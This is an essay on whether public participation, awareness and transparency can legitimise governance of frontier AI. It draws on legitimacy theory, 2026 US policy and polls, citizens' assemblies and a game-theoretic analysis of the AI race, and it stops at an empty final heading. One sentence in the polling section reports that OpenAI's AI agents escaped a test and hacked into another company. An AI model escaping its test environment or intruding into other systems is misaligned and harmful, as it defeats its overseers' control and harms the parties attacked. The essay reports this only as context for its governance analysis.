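# Can public awareness and participation make the governance of advanced AI legitimate? The arguments and the record of past technologies

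## Legitimacy and who decides about advanced AI now

Legitimacy is the right to make decisions that bind other people, or those people's belief that the right exists. Political theorists developed the idea for states. It has become a question about artificial intelligence because a handful of companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable models, and their choices affect people who never agreed to them. The best-known American frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The question is who may decide how fast such systems advance and under what limits. Those decisions include whether a company may train a model that could help someone break into a bank's computers, and whether it may release such a model before outsiders have tested it.

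Some writers want ordinary people to share in decisions about advanced AI. Others would settle for companies disclosing what they are doing, or would leave the decisions to elected representatives advised by experts. Some critics distrust any public participation that a company organises, and look to courts, unions, journalists and campaigners to contest its decisions from outside. Taken to its extreme, the case for experts becomes a case for rule by people chosen for their superior knowledge and virtue. The political theorist Robert Dahl called this guardianship and treated it as a permanent rival to democracy.

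### Acceptance and right

Descriptive legitimacy is the extent to which people accept that a body has the right to decide. Survey researchers can measure this roughly. Normative legitimacy is whether the body really has that right, whatever people believe.

School segregation in the American South shows how widely public acceptance can differ from rightful authority. In the early 1950s most white Southerners accepted segregation laws as the proper work of their state governments. That did not make the laws rightful, because the same states kept most Black citizens from voting on the rules that confined their children to separate schools. When the Supreme Court held school segregation unconstitutional in 1954, about a hundred Southern members of Congress denounced the ruling as an abuse of judicial power, and officials in several states resisted it for years. The Court had the right to rule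 as it did on any account that starts from equal citizenship, but much of the white South refused to accept that. Measured acceptance also depends on who is asked. A pollster who interviewed only Mississippi's registered voters in 1953 would have missed most of the people whom the laws hurt.

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Abiri (2026) uses legitimacy in its descriptive sense and separates it from alignment, the technical effort to make AI systems pursue the right goals safely. He argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a full-blown legitimacy crisis, because people also ask by what right someone set its goals. His evidence is that social media platforms made it easier to speak and organise and gave far more people an audience, yet the public still came to question why a few firms should decide who gets seen. The comparison is suggestive, but many complaints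 against platforms concerned bad results, such as false news and harm to teenagers, so it is unclear how much of the backlash was about the firms' authority rather than their performance.

Acceptance matters in practice because people who reject an authority sue it, evade it or vote to restrict it. But a company could raise acceptance with advertising or a well-staged listening tour, and that would not give it the right to decide.

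### Where legitimacy comes from

Writing about the European Union in the 1990s, the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf used Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people to distinguish input legitimacy, which comes from who has a say, from output legitimacy, which comes from how good the results are. Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, or more simply process legitimacy, to cover what happens in between. It depends on whether the deciders work competently and openly, answer for what they do, and listen to those with a stake.

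A developer might have to decide whether to release a model that is good at finding security flaws in software. The input legitimacy of that decision would depend on whether the people who bear the risk, or their representatives, had a voice in it. Its process legitimacy would depend on whether the company followed a rule it had published beforehand, gave its reasons and let somebody independent check them. Its output legitimacy would depend on whether the release left people better off, for example because defenders fixed more flaws than criminals exploited.

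Schmidt noticed that good results can make up, to a point, for the public having little say, and that giving the public a strong say can keep a government legitimate despite poor results. Good process can't make up for weaknesses in either. People hardly notice process when it works, but when it fails through corruption, secrecy or incompetence, they lose trust in everything else.

Output is an awkward basis for legitimacy in frontier AI, because the results are known only after the decision. A water company can point to decades of clean water, but a developer releasing a new kind of model has no such record for that model, and if the harm is large enough, nobody will be able to learn from it. The case for legitimacy therefore has to rest on input and process. Private companies can improve process. Abiri gives the example of Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's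 decisions about users' posts and publishes its reasons. In his view, such a body can help to justify how a platform uses its power, but not why the platform should have that power.

Both senses apply to all three kinds. For example, people may feel they have a say when they have none, or have a real say without knowing it.

### Knowing, seeing and having a say

Public awareness is what people outside the companies and governments involved know about AI development and its risks. Transparency is disclosure of how developers build, test and use AI, either to everyone or only to inspectors. Participation is any arrangement in which members of the public help shape a decision, from an invitation to comment to a binding vote.

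Public awareness does not guarantee transparency, and neither guarantees public influence. In June 2026, for example, President Trump ordered officials to draw up a framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced AI models. They finished it by the deadline of 1 August, and according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, the White House planned to brief companies on it but would not comment on whether the public would ever see it. In September a coalition of groups asked for its release, arguing in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that Congress needed the text to legislate and that public oversight of the government is central to democracy. Anyone who followed the news knew that the reviews existed, and publishing the framework would have added transparency, but neither would have given citizens any influence over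 what the reviewers look for.

Developers can be transparent to outsiders without making information public. For example, an embedded evaluator, an independent tester with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's systems, may learn a great deal that the public never does. One reason for this partial transparency is information hazard, the risk created by spreading true information, such as how to build a weapon.

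Participation varies mainly in how much power it transfers. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US housing department on citizen participation, ranked its forms on a ladder of eight rungs. The bottom two are manipulation and therapy, where officials hold meetings to persuade or soothe people. She called the next three (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism, because people may hear and speak but cannot make anyone act. Only the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control) let citizens bargain with officials on roughly equal terms or outvote them.

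Consultation means asking for public views while keeping the power to decide. When Trump announced a federal Super Intelligence Force in October 2026, he promised consultation but gave the groups consulted no vote. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump said the force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

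A mini-public is a small group, chosen by lot to resemble the population, that hears evidence, deliberates and reports. A large one that meets over several sessions and makes recommendations is called a citizens' assembly. The United States already has examples on AI, including the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI, which *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) lists among a growing set of experiments. How much power a mini-public has depends on what the body that convened it has promised. If officials may ignore the report, the members have little more power than someone who fills in a comment form. A binding referendum gives the public much more power, because voters make one decision themselves, though somebody else has usually written the question. In an election, voters choose the people who will make all the decisions, and can remove them later.

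Elections therefore fit the ladder badly, which is one of its limits. Arnstein was thinking of federal programmes in poor city neighbourhoods, and she admitted that dividing people into officials and residents was a simplification. She also ranked arrangements by power alone, so a hasty referendum outranks a careful assembly, regardless of who took part. The top rung is not always the best one either. If the residents of one county took full control of a model that people use worldwide, everyone outside the county would have the same complaint about them that they now have about the company.

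### Who decides in late 2026

Companies currently make most of the decisions about advanced AI. Managers choose when to start training a model and when to release it, and boards of directors supervise them. The leading developers have published safety policies that list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards the company promises to have in place before it goes further. Each company writes its own policy, is the first to judge whether it has complied, and can rewrite the policy. Legally, it does all this under the ordinary right of a firm to develop and sell a product. Abiri thinks that description understates the power of firms whose rules shape speech and access to knowledge around the world, and calls their position "de facto public authority without the ordinary pathways of public authorization".

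On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its terms at length. They describe four layers:

- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, with particular attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also undertakes that its models will not hack into systems.
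- A team inside the company checks that these controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes the same check from outside.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees to it that the company fixes what they turn up.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the arrangement is voluntary. On legislation, the signatories agreed only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" as the technology develops. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves". That summary is a little harsh on the external auditors, who could matter a good deal if they prove independent.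 In Scharpf and Schmidt's terms, the Accord is an attempt to improve process but does nothing for input, since the public has no part in any of the four layers.

Most of this had not yet happened by early December. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report published by iDNES.cz on 4 December, gave the timetable after company representatives met officials to discuss the next steps. Internal teams and external auditors were due by the end of the year, and the independent oversight committee, which is to judge compliance with the Accord, was due to hold its first meeting by 31 January 2027. Trump has called the agreement morally binding, but there is no legal penalty for missing these dates.

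The US government has meanwhile been setting up its own AI offices. The Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, is to coordinate federal work on AI and keep the country in the lead. On 5 November the Justice Department announced a task force to organise its criminal and civil enforcement on AI. According to the law firm Bracewell's summary of the founding memorandum, *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force will recommend enforcement priorities, write guidance on prosecutions, and advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation". It will target people who misuse or steal AI. Neither office is responsible for licensing new models.

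State legislatures have gone further than Congress. California and New York have passed laws that mainly require frontier developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents. But Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws that it considered too burdensome, according to Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026). An executive order alone cannot repeal a state law, so the outcome depends on Congress and the courts.

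The European Commission may hold the strongest formal power over these models. Under the European Union's AI Act, it supervises the companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. It can demand documents, test models, impose fines and, as a last resort, order a model off the European market. Its democratic credentials are indirect, because national governments nominate the commissioners and the European Parliament approves them. Scharpf and Schmidt developed their categories to judge institutions of this sort.

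### What Americans told pollsters

Several polling organisations asked Americans about advanced AI in the autumn of 2026. By then, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test and hacked into another company, and leaders of AI companies had themselves called for a slowdown. In interpreting these polls, the wording of the questions matters almost as much as the answers.

AP-NORC, a partnership of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults from its standing panel on 24–28 September whether AI in the United States was developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said too quickly, 8% said too slowly and a quarter said about right. Majorities in both parties said too quickly, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans giving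 that answer. In February, Pew Research Center had asked a similar question that included "not sure" among the answers. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 63% chose "too quickly" and 16% chose "not sure". The majority therefore does not seem to consist of undecided people whom a pollster pushed into an opinion, though two surveys seven months apart cannot prove it.

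Polls on what should happen to AI development give less consistent results. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a four-day online Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, ending on 20 September, in which 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing, 13% thought it would be a bad thing, and about a third were unsure or did not answer. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few of the 2,051 adults interviewed by CBS News and YouGov on 16–18 September wanted to stop AI completely. Yet in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 30% chose stopping and a further 47% slowing down. The wording probably explains the difference. Quinnipiac offered a stop to the development of powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated", and a person can want that conditional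 pause but still oppose stopping AI altogether.

ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, published on 21 October, in which 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. Respondents were almost evenly split on its effect on their own lives, with 50% calling it good and 49% bad. A third saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction.

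Rose argues that there are two simultaneous crises, fear of the technology and a lack of confidence in the institutions that are supposed to manage it. Polls support the second claim. In a Quinnipiac University Poll, 45% of respondents had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had "not so much", and 3% had a lot. Gallup (2026) found that 27% had at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Politicians do no better. Labow reports that in the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. The Associated Press story on that poll, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times), adds that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

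The figure closest to measuring input legitimacy comes from a Quinnipiac poll in March, which asked 1,397 adults whether organisations that represent their interests were leading the development of AI. According to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, 5% said yes and 47% said no.

This distrust doesn't show who should decide instead. In a December 2025 Fox News survey, 8 in 10 registered voters favoured a careful approach, but there was little agreement on who should regulate AI (Balara, 2025, *Fox News Poll*). CBS News found that people tended to want companies and government to do it together, and were reluctant to leave it to the companies. Independent rules are popular in the abstract, with 86% telling Quinnipiac that developers should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down.

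Most respondents to the CBS poll thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China does, but most also wanted to slow down. Other polls found less support for the race. Slightly under half of AP-NORC's respondents rated competition with China a very or extremely important aim for the government, compared with about 8 in 10 for keeping AI under human control. In a June survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it important to be the world leader in AI. When pollsters make respondents choose, most choose safety. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% favored developing AI safely and responsibly and 23% favored staying ahead of the rest of the world. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports a majority for stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. However, it is hard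 to oppose developing AI "safely and responsibly", and respondents who chose that option did not have to give anything up.

These polls are all American, but the companies' products are used worldwide. In a Pew survey of 25 countries in spring 2025, a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, and a median of 37% trusted the United States to do so. People outside the United States can't vote in its elections, and those who also live outside the EU don't have the European Commission to act for them.

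A poll of this kind is decent evidence of descriptive legitimacy, although people can distrust a company's leaders and still accept their right to decide, just as many tenants distrust their landlord but accept that he owns the building. It is much weaker evidence of considered judgment, meaning what people would think after hearing the facts and the arguments on both sides. Telephone respondents have a few seconds to answer and nobody to argue with. The questions leave out how long a slowdown would last, who would enforce it, and what the United States should do if Chinese developers carried on. Someone who answers "slow down" may have in mind a month of extra testing or a ten-year ban, and may never have had to choose between them.

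## The case for public participation

Supporters of public participation want ordinary people to learn about decisions on AI, argue about them and then influence them, rather than have companies or governments run AI by opinion poll. They object to who is invited to take part. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed "We Must Act Now", a four-sentence statement that called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI for the benefit of society. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale who helps to design citizens' assemblies, objected in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026) that society appeared in the statement only as a beneficiary. At least one signatory, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, seems to share her view. He said separately that the choices must be collective and democratic, according to *The World Must Decide How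 to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026).

### A say for people who bear the risk

A surgeon needs the patient's consent before operating, however good the odds, because the patient is the one who may die. No developer could get individual consent from everyone a new AI model might endanger, and those people can't opt out. The nearest substitute is a say in a collective decision. This argument assumes that it is wrong to expose people to a serious risk without giving them any say, even if the harm never comes, and that advanced AI exposes nearly everyone to such a risk.

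Developers' staff supply some evidence for the second premise. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. That is a personal estimate, and many researchers think it is far too high, but the premise would hold even at a much lower figure. A 1% chance over ten years is about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the limit that Britain's Health and Safety Executive has long used for industrial risks to the public.

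The argument rests on the all-affected principle, that everyone affected by a decision should have a part in making it. One ancestor of the principle is a Roman legal rule about joint guardians, that all must approve what touches all. Edward I of England quoted this rule when he summoned the clergy to parliament in 1295. Robert Dahl gave the principle its modern form in 1970 and warned that it was harder to apply than it looked.

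It is hard to decide who should count under the principle that people affected by a decision should have a say in it. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men who all want to marry the same woman. Her choice will change each of their lives, but none of them should get a vote on it. So being affected is not enough, and the principle probably has to cover only people whose basic interests are at stake and who cannot avoid the effects. The political theorist Robert Goodin also pointed out that the principle is circular, because who is affected depends on what the group decides, and what it decides depends on who is in it. He proposed including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which on most questions means nearly everybody. Some theorists would instead give a say only to people who have to obey the decision. That sets a clear boundary around a state's residents, but it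 would leave a Kenyan farmer with no say over a Californian model that could help someone design a crop disease.

A risk of human extinction affects everyone alive, so it is easy to decide which living people should have a say. This is harder for most other decisions about AI. A slowdown also affects patients waiting for a drug that AI might have discovered sooner, so the principle gives a say to people who want AI to develop faster as well as to people who fear it.

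Not everyone can take part in everything. In *AI governance*, DemNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, therefore recommends choosing people by lot so that the responsibility rotates. But a lottery gives people only an equal chance of a say, and in a global assembly of 1,000 that chance would be about 1 in 8 million. Someone who accepts the all-affected principle could reasonably prefer a vote for a legislator.

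### Risk, benefit and values

Engineers know more than other people about what a model can do, but they have no special authority on how much danger is worth accepting for how much benefit. Suppose evaluators estimate that a new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping someone to kill a million people. Six more months of work on safeguards would halve that chance, but would also delay a medical tool that would save 600 lives in that time. Releasing the model now means 1,000 expected deaths, all from an attack. Waiting means 1,100 expected deaths, 500 from an attack and 600 among patients who go without the tool.

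Counting expected deaths slightly favours release, but many people would still wait. They may think that a million deaths at once could destroy a country, while 600 separate deaths would not, or that a developer is more responsible for an attack its model made possible than for an illness it failed to cure. Others would count every death equally. Better engineering could improve the 1-in-1,000 estimate, but it could not show who is right.

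Even if engineers lack the authority to decide, it does not follow that the public has it. The argument also needs the premise of political equality, which holds that where nobody has a better claim to decide, the people who must live with the result should share the decision as equals. Critics such as the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubt that more participation is the right way to put equality into practice.

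Facts and values are also harder to separate than the example suggests. An evaluator who calls a model safe has already decided how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. The philosopher Richard Rudner made this point about science in general in 1953. The public therefore has a reason to help set safety thresholds as well as to join broad debates about the future, provided that lay people can follow the tests well enough. Studies of deliberation have examined whether they can.

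A public body can have this influence without taking part in every technical decision. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (2026) proposes that an assembly meet before any emergency to set the limits within which officials may act. An assembly could also judge afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately. During the emergency, officials would still have to work out what was happening, but they would not also have to decide for themselves what the public's priorities were.

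### Decisions people helped to make

Participation may also prevent conflict later. Residents who hear about a data centre only after officials have approved it are left to sue or protest. If they hear earlier, planners can still move the building or change its water supply cheaply, and residents who lose the argument at least know that someone answered them. Rose expects the same of AI policy in general. He says social media was deployed rapidly and then met a public backlash, and that involving the public in shaping AI would ease anxiety and increase adoption.

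In 2024, Taiwan used public deliberation to decide how to respond to fraudsters who were putting AI-generated likenesses of real people in online advertisements. Audrey Tang, the country's first minister of digital affairs, has described the process in speeches. According to Tang, the government sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers asking what to do, then chose 447 people to match the wider population. They deliberated online in rooms of ten, and an idea went forward only if its proposer convinced the other nine. An AI system then combined the proposals from 44 rooms into one package. Tang says that 85% of the assembly agreed to the package and the rest said they could live with it. Tang also reports that parties across the legislature supported it and that impersonation advertisements fell by 94% within a year.

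The support from several parties is the most relevant part of this evidence. If Tang's figures are right, the fall in advertisements shows that the measures worked, but a law drafted entirely by officials might have worked just as well. Fraudulent advertising is an easy subject because almost nobody defends it in public. A decision about whether to pause AI development would leave some people worse off whichever way it went, and the agreement of a few hundred participants might not carry much weight with everyone else.

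If this argument is right, participation raises descriptive legitimacy, which gives a company a practical reason to invite the public in. It does not establish that the public has a right to a say, which has to come from the other two arguments, about risk and values.

### A right to shape AI

In *Position: The Right to AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) make a more local case for participation. They draw on the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre, who argued in 1968 that residents, rather than planners and markets, should shape their city. In their view, AI has become infrastructure, like schools or water pipes, because it affects people's access to loans, jobs and public services. They conclude that individuals and communities have a right to help govern AI, not only to use it.

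Some advocates of public participation argue for it on grounds of democratic legitimacy and fairness to minorities, whose values a model trained on the majority's data may miss. They add that people need room to form their own views of what is true or valuable, and that a few companies' systems could narrow that room. They also argue that society produced the data AI learns from and should therefore own and manage that data collectively.

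Mushkani and colleagues adapt Arnstein's ladder into four levels of public power:

- Consumers use AI products and perhaps fill in a survey.
- Companies take some public feedback into account but keep control.
- Government agencies set rules and may consult the public.
- Citizens govern AI themselves, for example through local data trusts, shared ownership of training data, and assemblies that oversee how organisations use and audit it.

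The right to participate is most plausible where a local body buys or uses the system. If a city uses software to flag suspicious benefit claims, officials know who the claimants are, and the claimants may know things that the software's designers don't, such as why people with irregular shifts keep missing appointments. The city can also switch the software off. But a frontier developer has usually trained its model before any city sees it, and a city can't stop the model from helping a hacker elsewhere by refusing to buy it. The argument that people deserve a say because their data trained the system also applies to frontier developers, since they train on text that millions of people wrote. But having written some of that text seems a better reason to get a share of the profits than a vote on biosecurity.

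Ranking government control below citizen control is also questionable, because an elected government can fine a company that breaks the rules, a power that neighbourhood data trusts usually lack. Mushkani and colleagues are right, though, that agencies can overlook local knowledge and pursue their own aims.

### What "strong public buy-in" could mean

The best-known demand for a public say at the global level is the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at essentially every mental task. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Early signatories included the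 AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, as well as Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist.

The two conditions fit the argument about values, because scientists would judge whether developers can control superintelligence and the public would say whether it wants superintelligence at all. People could refuse even a safe superintelligence, for instance because they did not want to lose their jobs or depend on its owners.

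The Statement is one sentence long and does not define buy-in. A favourable poll would be the cheapest test of it, but probably the worst. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, points out that polls give only broad indicators of how the public may judge different proposals, and the autumn's surveys showed how much the results depend on wording. A vote in Congress would be more deliberate and would bind people, but it would represent only about 4% of humanity. National referendums would not settle what happens if Americans vote yes and Indians vote no, because the risk would cross borders.

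In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026), Kevin Frazier has also proposed a standing body that would give a sample of the public real influence. Its members, 100 randomly selected Americans, would train for three months and then serve two-year terms. They would choose three "constitutions", documents that set out the values and rules a model should follow, from drafts by developers, researchers and members of the public who gather 100,000 signatures. A developer that wanted federal contracts would have to train its model on one of the three. That is a form of buy-in to how companies build AI, but the members could not vote against building a more powerful model, so their choice would not meet the Statement's condition.

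If the condition is to be about rights as well as acceptance, people from many countries would have to hear the evidence and approve a specific plan before anyone carried it out, with a real option to refuse. The condition would also have to specify what share of people must approve for support to count as "strong". Many countries require more than a simple majority to change their constitution, and the case for a higher threshold is stronger here because voters could not repeal a superintelligence that had escaped control.

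The Statement is also lopsided, because it requires public support to lift the prohibition but not to impose it. Its defenders can say that people should not have to vote to be left alone. Someone whose child has an untreatable disease may reply that the prohibition does not leave them alone either, since it could delay a treatment.

### The race as a stag hunt

Even if the public wants to slow AI down, companies and governments are afraid to slow down first. In September 2026 Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for developers to improve their models more slowly, and the leaders of OpenAI and xAI publicly agreed. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argue that this agreement will not end the race, because each company fears the others and the American and Chinese governments fear each other. The international race also intensifies the domestic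 one, because "If we slow down, China wins" is the main argument of American companies and officials against binding regulation.

Landemore and Tang think both races resemble a stag hunt, a story that game theorists take from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any one of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather share the stag and leaves only from fear that someone else will, so confidence in the others is enough to keep them all at their posts. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, so promises are worthless unless breaking them is punished.

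To illustrate how much confidence a developer needs in the others, suppose that holding back is worth 10 to each developer if they all do it and 0 if anyone else races, while racing is worth 4 whatever the others do. If *p* is a developer's confidence that all the others will hold back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average. This exceeds the 4 from racing only if *p* is above 0.4, so the developer needs to be more than 40% confident.

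For there to be a 40% chance that every rival holds back, each one must be much more likely than that to do so. If there are five rivals and each independently holds back with probability *r*, all five hold back with probability *r*⁵, which passes 40% only when *r* is above about 83%. If each rival is 80% likely to hold back, the chance that all five do is only 33%, and the developer should race. At 90%, the chance is 59%, and the developer should wait. So ten more percentage points of trust in each rival could end the race without changing what anybody wants. If the rivals watch one another and tend to hold back or race together, less trust in each would be enough.

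The result depends on the payoffs, though. If a developer values racing at 8, perhaps because it thinks the dangers are exaggerated, it must be 80% confident that everyone else will keep to the slowdown, which means each of five rivals must be about 96% reliable. If it would rather win alone than share a slowdown, valuing the first at 12 and the second at 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and trusting its rivals will not stop it from racing. A slowdown would then require a penalty of more than 2 for racing.

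Landemore and Tang answer that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. The governments do not seem convinced. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) notes that Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated and that China's foreign ministry complained of fearmongering. Amodei himself would not let developers in democratic countries slow down by more than America's lead over China. In the example, his limit makes holding back alone less harmful. If holding back alone were worth 2 instead of 0, the confidence a side needs that the other will also hold back would fall from 40% to 25%, although a slowdown short enough to be safe for the leader may also be worth less than 10.

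### A citizens' assembly as the witness

Landemore and Tang say that if the race is a stag hunt, the players need verification and a witness they all believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, who could report whether a company was keeping to the agreed pace. But if a company hires the evaluators and sets the risk thresholds itself, rival companies have little reason to trust the result, and rival governments have even less. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of developers and national governments.

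In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) suggest governing AI through randomly selected citizens, drawing on examples from Swiss open-air assemblies to Indian village meetings. Landemore now thinks a full global process may take too long, so she would start with a quick online consultation, though she still sees the United Nations as the natural convener of a final assembly. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, describe an existing body that might also serve, a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly that began in 2024 with support from Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others. It started with climate change, and its organisers planned to turn to AI in early 2026. The related Citizens' Track on AI campaigns for citizen deliberation to become part of international AI governance. It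 was still designing community assemblies in September 2026.

A government might believe such an assembly because its members have little to gain from lying. Claudia Chwalisz, the founder of DemNext, says in the Denizen podcast's *Citizens assemblies* that people chosen by lot can't seek re-election and need no campaign money. Lobbyists also can't know in advance whom to court. A few hundred members from dozens of countries would be harder to capture than one auditor. Their public report would reach all the rivals at once, so each would know what the others had heard.

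But an assembly's independence also depends on who runs the lottery, pays for the meetings and chooses the experts who brief the members, and a suspicious government will ask who they are. A member from an authoritarian country may also have to go home to a government that dislikes the verdict. Washington could suspect a UN assembly of hostility to American companies, and Beijing could suspect one funded by Western foundations. Both governments have already rejected Amodei's call, and according to the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the state-run newspaper China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit".

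It is also unclear what the assembly could verify. Its members could not inspect a computer cluster or find a secret training run. They would depend on evaluators with access to chips, records and models, much as a jury depends on investigators and forensic laboratories. Unlike a court, a global assembly could not order witnesses from the Chinese or American state to appear. Kendra Schaefer, a technology analyst at Trivium China, suggests in the same podcast that after a major AI security incident Beijing would probably refuse to share what had happened. The assembly would then lack evidence when rival states most needed someone to establish the facts.

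Even with full access, the evaluators would need to know what to measure. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, the level the best models have reached. If he is right, two honest inspectors could disagree about whether a company was keeping to the agreed pace, and an assembly would have no technical way to settle the disagreement.

An assembly could do more to write the agreement than to police it. Its members could say which capabilities worried them most and how much delay they would accept. They could then check that evaluators had received the access they were promised and had applied the assembly's standards in their reports. Schaefer thinks that China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. China might more readily accept a limit from an assembly that included Chinese citizens than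 from an American chief executive.

Nothing would force either government to comply. Landemore compares the global AI constitution she hopes for to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which campaigners and governments have cited for decades. She would also penalise those who refuse to take part, for example by excluding them from joint safety research and favourable deals on chips. Those penalties could matter if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, but the states that make and buy the chips would have to impose them. *AI and democratic publics*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that responds to Landemore's earlier work, argues for focusing on enduring publics instead of temporary assemblies. That criticism applies especially to a slowdown, because a government that wanted to resume the race could wait until the assembly disbanded, unless domestic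 voters, parties and campaigners were holding it to the agreement.

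## The case for transparency

Voters and campaigners can hold a government to an AI agreement only if they can find out whether it is complying. Supporters of transparency think this kind of knowledge can provide much of the legitimacy that others expect from participation. They accept that most people will never help decide anything about a frontier model, but they think those who do decide can still have a right to do so if they act under rules that everyone knows and give reasons that others can check. This is a claim about process legitimacy, and it is attractive partly because a company could publish its rules next month, while a global vote may never happen.

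### Rules that survive being known

Immanuel Kant gave the publicity principle its best-known form in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). A ruler acts wrongly, he argued, if his maxim (the general rule he acts on) affects other people's rights and he could not announce it without defeating his own purpose. Suppose a developer's real rule were to release any model whose expected profits exceeded the expected fines. Announcing the rule would defeat its purpose, because legislators would raise the fines.

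The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) describes cases that are awkward for Kant's publicity test. A tyrant strong enough to crush all resistance can announce whatever he likes, so his maxims pass. Kant accepted that passing the test does not prove a rule just, but failing it may not prove a rule unjust either. If police announced the date of a raid on the mafia, they would find nobody there, yet the raid could still be just.

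Much of this second difficulty disappears if the test applies to general rules. Police must keep the date of a raid secret, but they can publish the rule that lets them do so and say who checks that they don't abuse it. A developer could likewise disclose that it withholds instructions for making a pathogen, and let inspectors confirm that it isn't using that rule to hide anything else. On this reading, people in power may keep secrets as long as the public knows what kinds of secrets they keep and why.

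The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that secrecy could make an act right, as with a useful lie that would do harm if everyone copied it. He also thought that the enlightened few should keep this doctrine to themselves. A developer might reason the same way about hiding a frightening test result to prevent a panic, but nobody outside the company could tell whether the secret was benevolent or self-serving. The philosopher David Luban argued that even if the public is foolish, secrecy makes sense only if the leaders are less foolish, which depends on how they got their jobs. Building a successful AI company doesn't clearly show that its leaders are less foolish than the public.

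John Rawls asked for more than Kant did. He wanted principles of justice to work as public rules, meaning that citizens know what the rules require, know that everyone else knows it too, and can tell roughly whether others are complying. Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, not about companies, but the last condition points to a weakness in developers' public safety policies, which is that outsiders cannot tell from reading them whether the company is complying.

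The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that Rawls was asking too much. He pointed out that people in wartime Britain expected each person to "do his bit", although nobody could have said exactly how much that was, and a good-faith effort was enough. Rawls's defenders can reply that good faith is enough when people give up little compared with what everyone gains. When the sacrifice is large, people reasonably want to know that others are making it too. A developer that gives up six months of its lead is surely in that position.

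### A duty to explain

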